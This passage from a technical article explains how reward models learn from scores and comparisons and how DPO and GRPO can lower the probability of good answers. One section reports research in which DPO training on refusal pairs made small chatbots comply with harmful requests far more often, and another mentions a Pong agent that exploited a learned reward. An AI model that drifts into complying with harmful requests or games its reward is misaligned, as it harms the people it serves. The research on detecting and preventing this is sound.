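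For linear models, which add up weighted features of an answer, neither method always does better. Suppose an answer is worth θ points for each correct fact it contains, and 99% of the answers to a prompt contain one fact while 1% contain two. Value regression can learn θ from every answer, since an answer with one fact scores θ plus noise. But in about 98% of pairs, both answers contain one fact, so their true gap is 0 whatever θ is, and comparing them gives no information about θ. By the least-squares formulas, an estimate of θ from differences has about 100 times the variance of an estimate from scores. If a marker had added 3 to every score, however, value regression would overestimate θ by almost 3, while differencing would still be right on average.

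A simulation by Lee and colleagues shows the same trade-off. Each simulated problem had 200 prompts with eight answers each, and the feature that mattered had the same value in most answers to a prompt. Value regression chose better answers than differencing when the scores contained no shift. When only 2% of answers had the less common value, differencing overtook value regression as the shift grew.

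Lee and colleagues tested differencing on language-model answers scored by three existing reward models. They collected 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and used the scorers to choose answers to the other 200. Differencing did better with all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512, it cut the shortfall from the best answer by 10% to 24%. Human labellers rarely judge that many answers per prompt, and InstructGPT's ranked nine at most, so the result is more relevant to scores that come from a program or another model.

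### A standard that moves between the items

Differencing removes the shift only if both answers in a pair share it. Suppose the two markers in the maths example are one person, who is generous on Monday and strict on Friday. A developer who pairs Monday's two-step answer with Friday's five-step answer gets a gap of 5 − 9 = −4, although the Friday answer is better by 3. The gap includes the marker's change of standard, and value-difference regression will learn that change as a difference in quality.

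This limits what differencing can do about unlearning. Suppose a trainer gives a robot 5 for staying and 3 for moving on the first day, and a week later gives it 1 for staying. Staying leads by 2 in the first day's scores, but moving leads by 2 if the later score for staying is paired with the old score for moving. This is the same error that made the TAMER-trained robot drive off. A developer could avoid it by pairing only scores from the same period, as Ji and Chen did. But a robot that always stays gets no new scores for moving, so the developer may have no recent scores to pair with those for staying.

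Subtracting one score from another also leaves in any change in how widely a person spreads their scores. If a marker starts using only the middle of the scale, all the gaps shrink. The order within each pair stays the same, but the model will underestimate how much the differences matter.

### Comparisons for robots and games

Much of the early interest in comparisons came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained the agent to maximise the reward the model predicted.

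Christiano and colleagues trained agents using human comparisons. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500, they made substantial progress on most of seven Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function, by giving 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour.

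"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, though the paper gives no data on this. In its test of scores against comparisons, both came from a program that knew the true reward, not from people. The reward model learned either from the exact total reward of each clip or from which of two clips had the higher total. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, while on Atari neither was consistently better.

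Human inconsistency can't explain the robotics result, because the program's scores were perfectly consistent. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble predicting the rewards because they varied so much in scale. On Atari they had already reduced most rewards to their sign, which removes that difficulty. The experiment is evidence that the loss matters, but it didn't test whether people are better at giving scores or making comparisons.

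In another of their tests, the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, and agents sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. People therefore have to keep judging while the agent improves, which is when their scoring standards are most likely to change.

### Translations scored and compared

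A year later, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) gathered direct evidence about people in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier attempt to improve a translation system with 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop had failed, and they suspected the ratings were unreliable. They asked students fluent in German and English to judge machine translations of TED talks. One group scored 800 translations on a five-point scale, and another chose between the same translations in 400 pairs. They showed a quarter of the items twice to measure how consistently each person judged them.

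The figures for agreement below are Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Five-point scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 16 | 14 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |

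The adjustment subtracts each rater's average and divides by the spread of that rater's scores, which removes differences in severity between raters but not changes in one rater's severity over time. Raters agreed with themselves more often when choosing between translations, but with so few raters the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). They also found choosing slightly easier, although they had trouble when two translations were similar or equally bad. The comparison in the last row is weaker than it looks, because Kreutzer and colleagues set different cut-offs for consistency in the two groups.

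They then trained one reward model on the adjusted scores by regression and another on the choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model trained on scores tracked a separate measure of translation errors more closely, with an absolute correlation of 0.22, against 0.13 for the model trained on choices. It also improved the translation system more when used as the reward. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the model trained on scores and to 27.8 with the model trained on choices.

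Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the advantage to the reliability of the adjusted scores, but their own simulation suggests another cause. When a fixed formula replaced the raters, the correlations were 0.26 for scores and 0.13 for choices, a gap at least as large as with human raters. Scores may have given the reward model more to learn from, since 800 scores carry more information than 400 choices about the same translations.

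### Ratings for robots

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, went back to the simulated robots and asked people to rate one clip at a time. Their loss treats ratings as classes, such as "bad" and "good". The reward model predicts a total reward for each clip, which the method rescales so that the lowest total in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁ and so on up to 1 divide this range into classes. For a clip with a rescaled total of R, the probability of class i is proportional to

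e^(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where a higher k means less noise in the ratings. With two classes, a boundary at 0.5 and a k of 30, a clip at 0.6 has about a 95% chance of a "good" rating.

The method sets the boundaries so that each class contains the same share of clips as in the person's own ratings. If someone calls 30% of clips good, the method classes the 30% with the highest predicted totals as good. This adjusts for how strict or lenient a person is, but the same boundaries apply to all the ratings, so someone who becomes stricter halfway through will still give the model conflicting labels.

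In the user study, twenty people with no experience of these tasks each trained one robot by rating clips and by comparing them, spending 30 minutes on each method in random order. The ratings had only two classes. People gave about 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons, but because each comparison involves two clips, they judged more clips per minute when comparing, about 17.4. They reported that comparing was more demanding and discouraging and that they felt less successful at it, though they liked the two methods equally.

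Ratings trained the robots about as well as comparisons did, or better. White and colleagues also report a consistent advantage for ratings among the three best-performing participants in each of two tasks, but this is weak evidence because they selected those participants afterwards. They changed both the question and the loss, so the study can't show which change helped. Participants also spent only half an hour with a robot, which is a short time for their standards to change, and White and colleagues list inconsistent ratings over longer sessions as an unsolved problem.

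It is also unclear how many classes to use. One of the researchers rated clips using between two and eight classes, and three to seven worked best. With simulated ratings, more classes helped one robot and hurt another. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) later found that moving the boundary between a simulated rater's classes changed how well a robot learned, even though the rater's underlying preferences stayed the same.

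### Ratings with a ranking loss

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, which keeps the ratings but changes the loss. At each step, R4 takes one clip from each rating class and ranks the clips by their predicted total reward. It then averages the squared differences between the predicted ranks and the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. R4 actually uses smoothed ranks, so that small changes in the model's predictions change the loss.

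Unlike the earlier loss, this one does not push all the clips in a class towards the same total. Kharyal and colleagues prove that if people rate without noise and the model can represent the true reward, this loss is lowest for exactly the reward functions that agree with the order of the classes.

The comparison with preference methods used simulated feedback on six simulated robots. R4 learned faster than the earlier rating method and three preference methods on three of the robots, and ended with higher rewards on four. Each method received the same number of labels, but a preference label covers two clips, so the preference methods received judgements on twice as many clips.

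Eight people then gave 100 ratings per task on one or two tasks, using between 4 and 12 classes each. R4 trained better robots from these ratings than the earlier loss did. Both methods used the same ratings, so this is an unusually clean test of the loss. But it included no human comparisons, so it doesn't show whether rating is better than comparing. The clips also came from a fixed collection, and the raters didn't watch a learner improve.

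Kharyal and colleagues expect people to adjust their standards. While the learner is poor, R4 uses several classes to distinguish bad clips. Later it merges these into one and adds new classes for better clips. This works for a person who needs finer distinctions among good clips, but not for one who starts giving the same behaviour a lower rating than before. If a trainer rates a slow sit 8 in week one and a better sit 5 in week four, a ranking loss that keeps both labels will teach the model that the slow sit was better.

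### The same answers, rated and compared

Chatbot developers seldom have ratings and preferences for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both at Nvidia for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer on several five-point scales, and then chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie.

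The two kinds of judgement largely agreed. The gap between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still shared a preference in 45.5% of cases. Pairs made by subtracting ratings leave out these preferences, and Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that such pairs trained Bradley–Terry models poorly. The question annotators are asked can therefore affect the reward model even when the loss stays the same.

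To use the strength of a preference, they multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so that a mistake on a "much better" pair counted three times as much as one on a "slightly better" pair. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Predict the helpfulness rating | 93.0 |
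| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Predict the rating, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with the last stage's changes extrapolated | 94.1 |

The last row comes from moving the model's weights further in the direction that training on preferences had moved them. In October 2024, the resulting model had the highest score of more than 140 models on the public leaderboard.

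A score near 93% on this many pairs has a sampling error of roughly half a percentage point, so ratings and weighted preferences performed about equally well. Combining them gave a modest gain, which makes sense because annotators often preferred one of two answers they had rated equally.

The ratings in this study were already partly comparative, because annotators could see both answers while rating. They probably applied the same standard to both, which makes it safe to subtract one rating from the other. Ratings of single answers, collected over months while a chatbot improves, could give worse results. RewardBench tests only whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score, so it can't detect when all of a model's scores are too high.

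The model trained on ratings usually predicts scores between 0 and 4, and each number has a meaning, such as 4 for a perfectly helpful answer. The best combined model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and have no such meaning on their own. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the rating model for filtering out bad training data, which requires a threshold, and the combined model for reinforcement learning.

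### Scoring one answer or judging two

A Bradley–Terry model learns from pairs but scores each answer separately when in use. Some other reward models need to see two answers at once and say which is better. They can notice small differences, but the number of judgements grows quickly with the number of answers:

| Answers to rank | Calls to score each one | Calls to judge every pair | Calls to judge every pair in both orders |
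|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

Scoring n answers takes n calls, while judging every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or about half of n². Developers often judge each pair twice, once in each order, because many model judges favour an answer for its position. Each comparison can also take more computation than a score. Wang and colleagues estimate that outputting only a score takes about as much computation as generating one token (a word or part of a word), while a judge that explains its choice can need hundreds of tokens. Their own explanatory judges scored 90.0 or less on RewardBench, below the models that score answers separately.

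In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) generate videos of rare traffic accidents for testing self-driving cars. For each scene, they make 16 videos, have a judge compare the vehicles in every pair despite the extra work, and reward each video by the share of comparisons it wins. They argue that training can amplify negligible differences between single scores into misleading rewards, so they count a win only if the judge is at least 85% confident.

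Comparing the pairs takes less computation than you'd expect from the number of pairs, because the large network that extracts features needs to process each vehicle image only once, and a much smaller network compares the features. A language model that reads two answers together and writes out its reasoning can't reduce computation this way. A win rate is also purely relative, so a video can get a high reward by being the least bad of 16.

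Another way to save calls is to judge the whole group at once. *RewardAnything*, by Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), takes a principle such as "favour clear language without jargon", a prompt and several answers, and gives every answer a score and a rank. This needs one call, instead of n calls to score the answers separately or about n²/2 to compare every pair. The answers share a reference point, but an answer's score may change if the other answers change, as with human ratings.

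### Learning a single score from pairs

Several recent systems learn from pairs of answers but write an assessment of each answer separately before scoring it. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) needs only pairs in which people or models have chosen one answer, without a score for either. Its reward model writes criteria for an answer, assesses it and scores it, several times for each answer in the pair. An assessment of the chosen answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and an assessment of the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the chosen answer's average.

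Jian and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the same data for comparison. Both sets of models below started from Qwen3 language models. RM-Bench varies the style of answers to test whether style misleads the judge.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| The same, Bradley–Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| The same, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 |
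| 14 billion parameters, before training | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| The same, Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| The same, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 |

The Bradley–Terry models did better on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench they did slightly worse than the models they started from. When the 8-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of eight answers from a small chatbot, PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of contests against another model's answers, and the Bradley–Terry model's picks won 14.7%. With answers from a stronger chatbot, the difference almost vanished. Both models used the same data, but PaTaRM also writes out its reasoning before it scores, so the gains don't show that its loss is better. Writing out the reasoning also means each score takes more compute, though the number of calls still grows with n.

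In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge images. Their first attempt used the Bradley–Terry formula to reward each assessment according to the gap between two scores. A wider gap always raises this reward, even when the order is already right. In the simple version of the formula, widening the gap from 3 to 5 raises the reward from 0.95 to 0.99. They found that training therefore pushed the scores of preferred images towards the top of the scale and those of rejected ones towards the bottom, so two good images that differed slightly could end up with very different scores.

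One way to keep a reward model from exaggerating the difference between two images is to give it a fixed reward once an assessment's score for one image exceeds the other image's average score by a set margin. With a margin of 1, gaps of 3 and 5 earn the same reward. A developer still has to choose the margin, which determines how large a score difference the model learns to give for a slight preference.

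Such a model can't learn from pairs alone what a middling score should mean. Bai and colleagues therefore trained theirs first on roughly 48,000 images with written criteria and scores, which a teacher model had drafted and experts had corrected, and then on about 4,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues had also trained on ratings first and preferences second. White and colleagues suggest the same order for robots, with ratings to teach roughly what is good and comparisons to separate clips that received the same rating. In all three cases the scale comes from the first stage, so if people's standards shifted while they were scoring, the shift would still affect the final model.

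It is unclear how widely the leading AI companies use such combinations. The published systems described in this section come from universities and from companies such as Nvidia, Tencent and the Chinese delivery company Meituan.

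## When a relative reading weakens good answers

A model trained on relative feedback can still unlearn good answers. The TAMER-trained robot drove off because its program treated a relative score as a fixed quantity, and COACH avoids that error by treating scores as relative. But DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), two widely used methods for training language models, adjust a model using only differences between answers, and both can make it less likely to give an answer that people preferred or that a program marked correct.

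### A loss that depends only on the gap

DPO uses pairs in which someone has preferred one answer, y⁺, to another, y⁻. Its loss for a prompt x is

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀ is the answer's probability under a copy of the model frozen before this training. β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grows, however probable the answers are.

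A whole answer has a tiny probability, because the model multiplies together one probability for each token. A log-probability of −10 is about 1 in 22,000. Suppose the preferred answer starts at −10 and the rejected one at −11:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Loss if β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −11 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −12 | −16 | 4 | 0.55 |
| The preferred answer rises | −8 | −12 | 4 | 0.55 |

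The last two rows have the same loss, although the preferred answer becomes about seven times less likely in one and seven times more likely in the other. When both answers become less likely, the pair loses about 90% of its combined probability. Probabilities must sum to one, so the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss improves. This is a common observation, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works on DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers.

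### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To see which happens, they gave small language models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then applied DPO to one prompt at a time. The probabilities below show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

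| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

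The largest fall in probability in the table did no harm, because the new answer still agreed with the statement and differed only in spelling. In smaller falls, probability moved to the opposite answer. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity or on interference between many training examples, but neither is necessary if displacement happens with one prompt and one-token answers.

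The cause that Razin and colleagues identify is similarity between the preferred and rejected answers, as the model represents them. A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and a token becomes more likely when its vector lines up with the model's internal state. DPO pushes that state in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one. Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, one for how strongly a word denies something and one for how emphatic it is. "No" minus "Never" is then (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1), which points away from denial. If training moves the internal state by that amount and leaves the vectors alone, the results are:

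| Token | Vector | Change in its raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (3, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

"No" has pulled further ahead of "Never", as the loss requires, and the model now says "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

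CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors along the preferred and rejected answers, and a higher CHES score means the two answers are more similar. Models were trained on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with CHES scores that differed between sets. Preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability when the scores were lowest. An earlier proposed predictor, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

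In their most worrying experiment, they trained two chatbots solely to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of answers that each chatbot had written itself. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the slightly better one. Training on these comparisons with DPO made the chatbots comply more often. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

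Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked best. Adding a term to the loss that rewards imitating the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more, so the drop was partly due to the choice of pairs. However, filtering meant discarding at least about 85% of the data, because the refusal rate fell again when the researchers kept more. The chatbots were also small and date from 2024, so current ones may not show a drop of the same size.

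### Replacement or unlearning

A good answer that becomes less likely isn't always a sign of trouble. When a dog learns to sit promptly, its slow sits become rarer, which is what the trainer wanted. The way to tell replacement from harmful unlearning is to ask whether the probability that left the good answer moved to better answers or to worse ones. If q(y) is the quality of answer y on a fixed scale, the change in average quality is

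Σ (π_after(y) − π_before(y)) × q(y)

Suppose a dog always gave a slow sit, worth 6, and now gives a prompt one, worth 10, half the time. Its average has risen from 6 to 8, which is replacement. In the example with two coordinates, suppose "No" is worth 1, "Never" 0.9 and "Yes" 0. The average falls from about 0.90 to 0.14, which is harmful unlearning, even though the DPO loss has improved.

The qualities have to come from outside the training pairs, because the pairs contain no information about answers that nobody compared. The safety experiment used the share of requests refused. Tracking only the preferred answer is not enough. In one experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO made preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also raised the probability of another non-preferred answer that the model had already favoured.

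Displacement is riskier on some tasks than on others. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that the displaced probability usually goes to acceptable answers there. A maths problem has few right answers, so probability displaced from a right answer is more likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to weaken models' mathematics and reasoning.

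### Holding up the preferred answer

Most of the later fixes treat the two answers in a pair differently. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a factor f below 1. With f at 0.75, the outcome in which both answers fall has a weighted gap of −2 + 0.75 × 5 = 1.75, and the one in which the preferred answer rises has a weighted gap of 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.75. Ordinary DPO gives both outcomes a gap of 3, so the factor makes the loss favour the one in which the preferred answer rises.

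Yang and colleagues prove that this helps the preferred answer in a single update whenever the changes that would raise each answer's probability point in broadly the same direction. This condition held for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs they checked, which is unsurprising given how similar paired answers can be. In one pair, both answers say that Dan got a Coke out of the cooler, and the main difference is that the preferred one calls him the protagonist. The adjustment also narrows the gap between preferred and rejected answers, so the model separates them slightly less reliably. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1.

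*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adds a term designed to keep the pair's total probability constant. If the total stayed exactly constant in the first example, a gap of 4 would put the preferred answer at about −9.7 and the rejected one at about −13.7, so the preferred answer would have to rise. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adjusts how hard training pushes down the rejected answer based on the pair's current probabilities. *ACPO* (2026) found that the problem also occurs in a model that takes both images and text. Under DPO, the model's preferred answers rose briefly, then kept declining. They stayed fairly stable when constraints put most of the pressure on the rejected answers.

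Adding an imitation term is the simplest fix. The method in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) includes one, and the preferred answers largely kept their probability. This is weak evidence for the term, because the study included no run of the same training without it.

Researchers agree less about filtering. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, including those that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and organises training by difficulty. On UltraFeedback, it outperformed both DPO with an imitation term and another loss designed to prevent displacement. Similar pairs may therefore contain useful information that ordinary DPO handles badly. Both findings can be true because overall answer quality and the refusal of harmful requests are different measures, and a gain in one can hide a decline in the other.

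### Scoring an answer against its group

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, does not need pairs. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a program or reward model gives each a reward, and the method turns reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two groups of four show what the division does:

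| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the first three | Advantage of the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.0433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

An answer worth 0.9 gets the same penalty as a worthless one. The last answer is a tenth as far below the mean in the second group, but the standard deviation is also a tenth as large, so dividing one by the other gives the same result. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The last answers' advantages would then be −0.75 and −0.075, so the penalties would differ in size, but the answer worth 0.9 would still become less likely.

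If the missing 0.1 reflects a real flaw, the update shifts the model from a good answer toward better ones, but far more strongly than the flaw warrants. If it is noise in a reward model, training makes a good answer less likely for no reason.

### Correct answers that run long

Length penalties make such small differences common. Models trained by reinforcement learning tend to write long answers, so developers often subtract a little reward for each extra token. *APR* (2026) considers a group in which every answer is correct and only the lengths differ. If L is the length that counts towards the penalty, the reward is 1 − βL, where β now sets the size of the penalty. The advantage becomes

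−(L − mean L) / standard deviation of L

β has disappeared, so a developer who makes the penalty a thousand times smaller changes nothing in such a group.

Groups that mix right and wrong answers are safer, but a correct answer in one can still get a negative advantage. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three correct answers start with a reward of 1 each and three wrong answers with 0. A length penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The third correct answer's advantage drops from 1 to −0.17, because 0.2 is below the new group average of 0.255. *DRPO*'s method keeps right and wrong answers apart when it calculates the penalty, so a long correct answer gets less encouragement but never a negative advantage.

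Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, show that the problem has no complete solution within GRPO. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so when nearly all the answers are correct, some of the longer-than-average ones must get a negative advantage, however small the length penalty. So they aim only to keep a correct answer of average length from getting a negative advantage. Their method divides each reward by 1 + α × (length / average length), using a short trial to find the largest α that almost always achieves this. It also drops groups in which every answer earns the full reward.

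Their method made correct answers shorter without reducing accuracy. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO reached 57.1% accuracy with about 11,100 tokens per answer. The same model trained with their method reached 60.1% with about 7,900.

An earlier length penalty lowered a smaller model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems. The model started at 83.9% and reached 87.2% with ordinary GRPO, but it fell to 60.5% with the penalty at its stronger setting, so training had shifted probability to wrong answers. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, a model trained with the penalty skipped the working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to another division by a standard deviation, this time of the answers' lengths. Those lengths hardly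 vary on easy problems, so a few extra tokens brought a severe penalty.

### Shrinking advantages and fading praise

A right answer's advantage also shrinks as a model improves, much as a teacher praises a step less once a student has mastered it. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if answers are either right or wrong and a share p of the group is right, a right answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong answer's is −√(p/(1 − p)).

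| Share of right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 99% | +0.10 | −9.95 |

In a study by Ho and colleagues, people teaching a virtual dog also praised it less over time for a step it had mastered, while still punishing errors firmly. But their praise stayed well above zero, whereas the advantage in GRPO falls to zero when every answer is right.

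A TAMER learner would have lowered its estimate of the step's value when the teachers gave smaller scores. In GRPO, a smaller advantage does no harm by itself, because the method doesn't estimate what an answer is worth. An advantage of 0.10 still makes the answer slightly more likely, and an advantage of zero doesn't change its probability. A good answer is weakened only when its advantage turns negative, which can happen to a right answer only if rewards are graded, so that some right answers get more than others.

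Shrinking advantages do have a drawback. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems and found that it quickly stopped learning from the easy ones and improved slowly on the hard ones, because it rarely produced a right answer to reinforce on those. Its confidence also approached 100% for both right and wrong answers. They improved accuracy by giving more weight and more attempts to questions that were difficult but solvable for the model.

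### Good steps inside wrong answers

Even with simple right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO can indirectly make correct answers less likely. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a solution has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, GRPO lowers the probability of all ten. Correct answers that share those nine steps can then lose probability too.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this by giving small models one GRPO update per question and checking how the probability of the right answers changed. It barely rose for many questions and fell for some. The worst cases were questions where the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. When they removed all penalties on wrong answers, the probability of right answers usually rose far more,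 but the trained model performed 1.3% worse on average than with ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most lowered the right answers' probability worked better than either method.

Downward pushes are therefore useful, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that they keep a model exploring instead of settling too early. The team measured whether each part of an update moved a model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. In GRPO, the upward pushes did so and the downward ones worked against them, which is consistent with this explanation.

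The damage can be much greater when a model acts in several steps. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models that search for information before they answer. From about training steps 60 to 120, rewards kept rising while the probability of correct responses fell. Then the fall accelerated, the updates became enormous and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a good search, so GRPO was repeatedly penalizing good searches. The probability of that first search collapsed, and the model began to write random tokens.

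By the test, this is clearly harmful unlearning, and for 60 steps it was not visible in the average reward. The researchers' fix adds a penalty only when a response's probability falls, and only to the tokens responsible. This prevented the collapse and improved results over ordinary GRPO by 45.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

### When the other answers affect the reward

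Some developers reward variety so that a model doesn't give everyone the same answer. An answer's reward then depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group's mean reward then changes what training optimises. In a group of K answers, GRPO gives an answer's effect on the others' rewards a weight of −1/(K − 1), when the correct weight is +1. An answer that raises the others' rewards by being different therefore loses credit for it.

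When a group has two answers, the variety bonus has no effect. Suppose both answers have a quality of 0.8 and the reward is quality × (1 + 2 × difference). Two completely different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. The rewards within each group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about variety.

Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, where the model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, the model should say no 40% of the time. The theory predicts that GRPO with two answers per question will settle on yes every time. In the experiment, training with two answers raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. With four or eight answers, the error ended at about 0.18, hardly better than before training. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer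 with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, and cut the error to 0.08 with two answers.

In a second experiment, on open-ended requests, GRPO with two answers per prompt raised the quality of a single answer from 7.58 to 9.04 but reduced the number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.33 to 2.65. Whether this counts as harmful unlearning depends on what the designer wants. It is replacement if the user needs one good answer, but a loss of good answers if the user asked for ideas.

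### What relative updates protect against

Despite these failures, subtracting the mean usefully cancels a marker's leniency, as value-difference regression does, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a change of scale, such as when a new reward model doubles every reward. GRPO also compares answers that one version of the model wrote to one prompt, and normally one scorer rates them all. A standard that rises from week to week therefore can't produce outdated estimates like those that misled the TAMER robot.

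Like other baselines, the mean also reduces noise. Suppose two answers have rewards of 100 and 101. Without a baseline, training pushes both up hard, and random variation in which answers the model writes easily hides the small difference between them. With the mean subtracted, the pushes are −0.5 and +0.5. But as Gao and colleagues explain, the baseline cancels out on average only if each reward depends only on its own answer. This guarantee does not cover dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to groups whose rewards barely differ.

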